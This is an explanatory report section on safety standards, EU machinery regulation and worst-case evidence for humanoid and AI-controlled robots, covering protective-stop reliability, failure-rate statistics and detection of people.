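A more suitable standard, ISO 25785-1, is being developed for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide to this and four other ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots. None of the five had been published by September 2026, and ISO 25785-1 had no publication date. A new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was in its final approval stage. The same humanoid can fall under different standards in a factory and in a hotel, so a buyer has to decide what the robot will do before checking whether it complies.

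In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Annex III requires that machines with "self-evolving" behaviour do not act outside their defined task and movement space, which is a hard constraint. Annex I lists systems that use self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function, and an independent body must assess these before sale. A learned policy behind a conventional safety layer seems to avoid this assessment, because the learned part does not perform the safety function. This gives manufacturers a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the learned policy separate from the safety layer.

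Companies usually show that they comply with the law by following a *harmonised standard*. A product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU gave the new ISO 10218 this status on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive, according to IBF Solutions. No harmonised standard fully covers walking humanoids. Manufacturers can still sell these robots, but they have to make the safety case themselves, and customers will find it harder to compare those cases.

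### Worst-case evidence and average scores

Daniele Pucci, who heads the humanoid robot company Generative Bionics, told Robotics & Automation News (*Interview with Generative Bionics CEO*, 2026) that a machine can be "clever on average" without being "safe in the worst case". Almost all the results in the earlier sections are averages, including success rates, mean safety costs and shares of runs without a violation, but safety engineers ask what happens when the policy is wrong.

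Average success rates are a poor guide to the safety of a robot that acts thousands of times a day. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day at a 99% success rate and one at 99.99%. A benchmark score also applies to only one version of a policy, and retraining can make it invalid.

Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* therefore calls for safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Such a layer is practical because engineers can test it once and keep it while the policy changes. They also have an established measure of its reliability. By default, ISO 10218-2 requires performance level d for a protective stop, the kind a sensor triggers when someone comes too close. Under ISO 13849-1, the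 standard for such control systems, this means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

So even this requirement permits three or four failures a year in a fleet of 500 robots running 20 hours a day. Each failure would leave a robot unable to stop when it should, but it would injure someone only if they were in the way before the fault was noticed.

Testing alone could hardly establish such a low rate in advance. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even if none had failed dangerously, this would only show a rate below about one in 22,000 hours, and the earlier models logged their hours behind barriers. Engineers reach level d by analysing the failure rates of components and adding backups and self-checks. This method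 works for relays and processors but not for a neural network's mistakes.

A proof that a robot will stop in time assumes that it has noticed the person, which is the best argument for statistical tests. No one can prove that a camera system will recognise a worker crouching behind a trolley, so testers have to measure how often it fails. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* quotes the researcher Alexander Robey, who says that fixed shutdown limits were often enough when designers could foresee most risks. Robey argues that robots that respond to many kinds of input need several layers of checks, including some that take context into account.

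The worst case also depends on which harms the designer considers. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact, giving the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. Their claim is somewhat overstated, because ISO 10218-2 also has clauses on fire, hazardous substances and cybersecurity. But a distance monitor would allow the robot to hand over the knife gently, and only tests like those in HazardArena would reveal the problem.

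Safety engineers should insist on worst-case evidence for anything a separate safety layer can enforce, including limits on speed, force and distance. For detecting people, they need statistics. A useful figure would be the number of people missed per thousand encounters, not the task success rate. It should come with a confidence limit and separate results for difficult cases, such as crouching or partly hidden workers. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* proposes mandatory testing and certification for AI-controlled robots, and a certificate could require both kinds of evidence.

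A humanoid robot has to keep its balance to stop safely. Before it works without barriers, its manufacturer would have to show how often it falls during an emergency stop, including when it is pushed, carrying its heaviest load or has a failed motor. Until manufacturers publish such figures, a barrier is the safer choice, even though it takes up floor space and rules out many of the jobs for which companies want humanoids.
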